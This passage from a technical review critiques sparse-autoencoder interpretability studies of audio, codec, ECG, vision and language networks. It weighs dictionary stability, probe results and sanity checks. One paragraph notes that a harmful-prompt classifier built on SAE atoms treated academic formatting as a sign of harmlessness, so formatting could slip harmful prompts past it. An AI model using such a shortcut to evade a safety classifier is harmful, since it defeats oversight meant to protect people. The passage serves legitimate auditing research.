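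A linear probe, a new classifier that predicts a label from the code, can connect the atoms to a decision. Each atom's contribution to the probe's logit is exact, but it explains only the probe. *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (Paek, Zang and colleagues, 2025) used probes to relate atoms to the pitch, loudness and timbre of music. The probes identified pitch correctly 75 to 87% of the time, but timbre at most 46% of the time. Such results show that the code contains the information, but not that the original network uses it, so Shi and colleagues place a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of claims.

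Researchers can also use the removal tests and attribution rules that CRAFT and similar methods apply to their atoms.

### AudioSAE: atoms for speech, music and noise

In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on every encoder layer of Whisper, a speech recognition system, and HuBERT, a network that learns from unlabelled speech. Each SAE had 6,144 atoms, of which BatchTopK kept 50 per frame on average. They used about 2,800 hours of speech, music and environmental noise for training.

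Some atoms responded to recognisable events such as laughter, sneezing, or the beginning and end of speech. The best single atom for whispering reached an F1 score of 0.6, but no single atom reliably detected breathing or animal sounds. The researchers also used audio captions to generate descriptions of atoms automatically, which worked for ringing alarms and birdsong. But the captioning model was trained mainly on music and sound effects, so an atom for the syllable "ba" was described as "a man is speaking".

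To see how widely each concept was spread across the atoms, the researchers trained classifiers on the rebuilt activations. Between 10 and 150 atoms contained most of the information about the speaker's sex or background noise, while accents and emotions took 500 to 3,000. Erasing accent information required removing about 2,000. In a test with spoken letters, removing 1,152 atoms almost entirely erased the vowel "A", and recognition of the other vowels stayed fairly stable until more than 27% of the dictionary was gone. The abstract of "AudioSAE" presents the removal of "only" 19 to 27% of the atoms as a success. The result does indicate some separation between vowels, but an explanation with 1,152 atoms is too long for a person to read.

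The experiment closest to explaining a decision concerned Whisper's false detections of speech in recordings that contain none. Aparin and colleagues found the 100 atoms most strongly associated with this error and shifted their coefficients in the opposite direction. False detections fell from 37% of non-speech recordings to about 11%, while the word error rate on real speech rose from 5.1% to 5.5%. A baseline steering method reduced false detections only to about 22%. Tripling the shift almost eliminated them but raised the word error rate to 98.4%. Because the shift changed Whisper's own output, the experiment is better evidence than a probe that the atoms influence the decision, although it doesn't show which of the 100 mattered.

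### Reading accents from compressed speech

In *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied codecs, which are networks that compress sound into a short series of codes and rebuild it. They averaged each codec's representation over a recording, trained TopK SAEs on the averages, and used logistic regression to tell American from British accents. They did this for four codecs and 16 combinations of dictionary size and sparsity.

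Accent recognition was always worse with the sparsest codes than with the raw representation. The F1 score fell by 3 to 9 percentage points for the codec DAC, by 5 to 6 for SpeechTokenizer and by 16 to 20 for one version of EnCodec. The losses nearly disappeared when the SAE could use more atoms per recording.

Wang and colleagues also separated the identity of the active atoms from their strength. They gave one classifier only the list of active atoms and another only the coefficients, sorted by size and without the atoms they belonged to. For SpeechTokenizer, the identities were much more informative: using them alone lost about 7 points, against 24 to 29 for the strengths. For DAC, the sorted strengths were more informative than the identities, and they did better than the full code in three of four dictionary sizes.

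The researchers treat a small loss as a sign of interpretability, and DAC usually ranked first. But the loss measures how much information survives in the sparse code, and interpretability also requires that people can understand the atoms. Naming the atoms would also explain little if a classifier can recognise an accent without information about which ones are active.

### CADENCE: atoms for heart signals

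DictXAI explained a heart-signal classifier with waves whose widths were known in advance. *CADENCE* (Duan, Naik and colleagues, 2026) instead learned atoms from the sixth and last layer of CSFM, a transformer pretrained on electrocardiograms. CSFM cuts each of the 12 leads, which record the heart from different angles, into 100-millisecond pieces, so a ten-second recording gives 1,200 tokens of 768 numbers each. The SAE learned 8,192 atoms from about nine million tokens, with about 128 active per token.

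About 21% of the atoms were dead. In a larger dictionary of 32,768 atoms, 70% were dead and the reconstruction was barely better.

The researchers tested how well the atoms identified 16 diagnoses. Their measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a recording with the condition scores higher than one without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Basis for the diagnosis | Mean AUROC |
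|---|---|
| Best single raw dimension | 0.78 |
| Best single atom | 0.88 |
| Probe on all raw dimensions | 0.929 |
| Probe on all atoms | 0.946 |

Single atoms were clearly more useful than single dimensions. One atom identified a slow heartbeat with an AUROC of 0.98 by responding to the long pauses between beats. But the researchers chose the best atom from 8,192 candidates and the best raw dimension from 768, both using the test recordings. Comparing the atoms with 8,192 random mixtures of the raw dimensions would show how much of the atoms' advantage comes from having more candidates. Some diagnoses have no good single atom. For an enlarged left ventricle, the best atom reached an AUROC of 0.68, while the probe on all atoms reached 0.875.

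The probes' smaller difference is harder to interpret because Duan and colleagues also summarized the two inputs differently. They used each atom's maximum over the recording but averaged the raw activations, which dilutes brief events. The atoms' advantage was 0.031 for premature beats, which may occur once in ten seconds, and 0.001 for atrial fibrillation, which usually lasts throughout the recording. This pattern would be expected if using the maximum accounted for part of the gain, although atrial fibrillation also left little room for improvement. A probe on the maxima of the raw activations would show whether it did.

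For the paper's ablation test, the researchers trained linear predictors on the averaged raw activations, used integrated gradients to find the atom that contributed most to each prediction, and removed it. The logit for one conduction disorder fell by 0.62, enough to lower a probability of 95% to about 91%. Removing a random atom or one for another condition had no effect.

This result follows almost entirely from the arithmetic. Because the decoder and the predictor are both linear, removing an atom lowers the logit by exactly that atom's contribution, and the researchers had picked the atom with the largest contribution. They also chose the atom for another condition because it was at right angles to the predictor's weights, so removing it could not change the logit. The test confirms the calculation but doesn't show that CSFM itself uses the atom.

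A language model wrote descriptions of 1,000 atoms and used them to predict when each would be active on new recordings. Its predictions had a median correlation of 0.65 with the actual activity. On PTB-XL, an independent collection labelled by cardiologists, the best atoms from the unchanged dictionary averaged 0.825, compared with 0.720 for the best raw dimensions.

### Archetypal SAE: anchoring atoms to real data

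Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points can learn quite different atoms. In an example from *Archetypal SAE*, the second most important atom for "rabbit" in one run had no close match in another. Two users could therefore get different explanations of the same photograph from the same network.

To measure stability, the researchers pair the atoms of two dictionaries in the way that makes them most similar overall, and average the similarity of the pairs:

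stability = max over pairings π of (1/K)(d₁·d′_π(1) + … + d_K·d′_π(K))

All atoms have length 1, so identical dictionaries score 1 even if their atoms are in a different order. TopK SAEs on DINOv2 scored 0.54. This average could mean that about half the atoms reappear in a new run, as the paper suggests, or that every atom changes direction considerably.

An ordinary SAE can place an atom anywhere in activation space. Archetypal SAE requires each atom to be a weighted average of real data points. Using all the data would take too much computation, so the researchers first summarise it with 32,000 cluster centres c₁, …, c_n. The relaxed version, RA-SAE, then learns atoms of the form

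d_j = w_j1 c₁ + … + w_jn c_n + λ_j

where the weights w are non-negative and sum to 1, and λ_j is a correction with a limited size. With the centres (2, 0) and (0, 2) and no correction, an atom could be (1.5, 0.5) but not (3, −1). The correction allows it to move slightly off the line between the centres, because the centres don't include the most extreme data points.

| Method, with 2,000 atoms on DINOv2 | Variance explained | Stability |
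|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| RA-SAE | 89.3% | 0.93 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.93 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 |

RA-SAE matched the stability of the NMF variants and lost almost no accuracy compared with TopK. The constraint may not be the only reason for this stability, because the published pseudocode starts training with the atoms placed on the first cluster centres in the list. Runs that share this list start from the same dictionary, while ordinary SAEs usually start from random directions. Starting an ordinary SAE from the same centres would separate the effect of the constraint from that of the starting point. The training procedure also matters, since Nelson and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.84 between ordinary TopK dictionaries on DINOv2, using a different procedure and 4,096 atoms.

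The researchers also made collages of four objects and checked whether each object got its own atom. The average accuracy on DINOv2 was 0.81 for TopK and 0.94 for RA-SAE. For comparison, in a collection with 20 kinds of object, an atom that never responded would have an accuracy of 0.80.

In a third test, the researchers compared the atoms with the class weights in each classifier's last layer. With 32,000 atoms on a vision transformer, the average similarity between a class's weights and the closest atom was 0.29 for TopK and 0.50 for the loosest version of RA-SAE. Closer atoms are more likely to affect the logits, but an atom identical to a class's weights would only repeat the label, as FLINT's attributes did in the last block.

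### Location in the image

As in ICE, each position in the activation grid is a separate sample, so an atom's coefficients form a map of where it is active. In these experiments, the grid is 14 by 14 for DINOv2 and 7 by 7 for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. RA-SAE's atoms on DINOv2 included one for dogs' shadows and one active on barbers but not their customers.

The barber atom could hardly work from a single patch, because the difference depends on the rest of the scene. A transformer exchanges information between patches, so a patch's activations can describe things elsewhere in the image. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) examines an extreme case in DINOv2, where a small share of patches have unusually large activations. These patches tend to lie in plain background, so a strong coefficient on a patch of empty sky may have little to do with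 the sky.

Atoms could also encode position. Transformers receive information about each patch's position in the image, and if the activations contain that information, an SAE could learn an atom for "bottom left corner". *Archetypal SAE* mentions a cluster of atoms for spatial concepts such as "underneath", but "underneath" is a relation between objects, and the paper doesn't test for absolute position. The closest evidence is in CADENCE, where some atoms respond only to particular leads. One could test an image atom by shifting the photograph and checking whether the atom's map moves with it.

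### Known atoms, frozen atoms and random networks

An SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the right atoms. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 known atoms, about 20 of them active at a time. When all atoms were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 atoms, while TopK recovered 99.9%. When some atoms were much rarer than others, as in real data, TopK recovered 43% and the other three types recovered 7 to 9%, mainly the most common atoms.

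AudioSAE and CADENCE use BatchTopK. Their dictionaries have only 8 to 11 times as many atoms as dimensions, compared with 32 times in this test, so recovery may be easier. Still, the result suggests that they miss rare patterns, which can include the shortcuts a user most wants to find.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on language models while holding parts of the SAE at, or close to, random values. On one model, these restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for the quality of automatic descriptions, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's knowledge. One restriction is fairly loose, because it lets each atom turn up to 37 degrees from its random starting direction, which in a space with 2,304 dimensions is enough to give it a similarity of 0.6 with any chosen direction. Even so, the results show that high scores on these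 tests are weak evidence of well-learned atoms.

A related test randomises the network instead. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with trained weights and on copies with random ones. A language model described each atom and then judged whether marked words in new texts fitted the description. In the larger models, atoms from random networks scored about as well as atoms from trained ones. Text itself has a sparse structure, which a random network may preserve, so a readable atom can reflect the input rather than anything the network learned.

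Still, the atoms became less tied to single words in the deeper layers of trained networks, but not in those of random networks. CADENCE shows a similar trend, with the best atom's average AUROC for diagnoses rising from 0.73 in the first layer to 0.88 in the sixth. This makes it less likely that its atoms merely describe the signal, but the same test on an untrained copy of CSFM would be more convincing.

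### Why larger dictionaries split concepts

Sparsity itself can distort the atoms. Dorrell (2026) proved in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* that in an optimal sparse dictionary, no atom is active only when another one is. Suppose a network represents "dog" and "curly coat" as two directions at right angles, and adds them to represent a poodle. Rebuilding the poodle from both directions takes two coefficients of 1, for a total penalty of 2. A dedicated poodle atom of length 1 points halfway between them and needs a single coefficient of 1.41. Learning a poodle atom therefore lowers the penalty, and the dog atom is then inactive on poodles. TopK has a similar effect because it limits the number of active atoms, and the poodle atom replaces two.

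As a result, a user who removed the dog atom would see no change for a poodle, and might wrongly conclude that the network recognises poodles without using any general representation of dogs.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports the corresponding pattern in trained SAEs, where larger dictionaries may add narrower combinations of concepts as well as concepts that smaller ones missed. Dorrell's analysis suggests that this continues as the dictionary grows, until every direction in the data has its own atom, so no dictionary size gives the network's "true" list of concepts.

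### Simpler probes and unknown features

If SAEs isolate the concepts a network uses, classifiers built on their atoms (SAE probes) should do especially well when data are poor. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models, under conditions of scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. SAE probes sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods did not consistently improve results. SAEs also initially seemed useful for finding spurious correlations, but simple methods achieved similar results.

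*Position* (2025), a reply to such findings, argues that SAEs are more useful for finding concepts that nobody had in mind. In the tests where SAEs did badly, the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. Aparin and colleagues describe an example from earlier work, a linear classifier for dangerous prompts that used SAE atoms as its input. One atom responded to academic formatting, and the classifier treated it as evidence that a prompt was harmless. People could exploit this to get harmful prompts past the classifier.

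This is a good answer for auditing a classifier, because a probe can only detect a shortcut that someone has already thought of. But it doesn't address the results with random networks. An atom can suggest a new shortcut, but the user still has to change the feature in the input or remove the atom to see whether the decision depends on it.

### Making atoms and codes repeatable

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) separates atoms that recur in a second training run from "orphans" that don't. Recurring atoms strongly tended to respond to similar contexts and to have similar descriptions in both runs. The share of atoms that recur varies greatly, even within one network. In AudioSAE, a second run recovered 7% of the atoms in HuBERT's first layer, 70% in its tenth and 51% in its twelfth. The AudioSAE paper's summary that over half remain consistent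 is therefore true only of some layers.

A stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. Nelson and colleagues proved that two encoders can use the same dictionary and reconstruct the data equally well, yet activate different atoms on some inputs. They also proved that both atoms and codes become nearly unique when the reconstruction is accurate, the atoms occur in varied enough combinations, and atoms that are active together are nearly at right angles to each other.

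They changed the standard TopK SAE in three steps to bring it closer to these conditions. The first allowed negative coefficients, so that one atom could replace two opposite ones. The second penalised overlap between atoms that tend to be active together. The third replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines its code five times. On artificial data with randomly drawn atoms, the full version was almost perfectly repeatable, with a code overlap of 0.997 between runs, up from 0.11. The results on real activations were different.

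| SAE | DINOv2, atom similarity | DINOv2, code overlap | Pythia, atom similarity | Pythia, code overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative coefficients | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With the overlap penalty as well | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error on both networks but the least repeatable codes, which the researchers attribute to difficulties in training it. Greater repeatability didn't make the atoms better at detecting known concepts in Pythia, a language model. Accuracy was 90.9% for the standard SAE and between 90.6% and 90.8% for the modified ones.

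Each code in these experiments had 40 active atoms. An overlap of 0.59 on DINOv2 means two runs share about 30 of these atoms for a typical patch, compared with 27 for the standard SAE. An explanation built on atoms that the runs don't share could change with the next training run, so it is worth training several SAEs and relying mainly on the atoms that recur.
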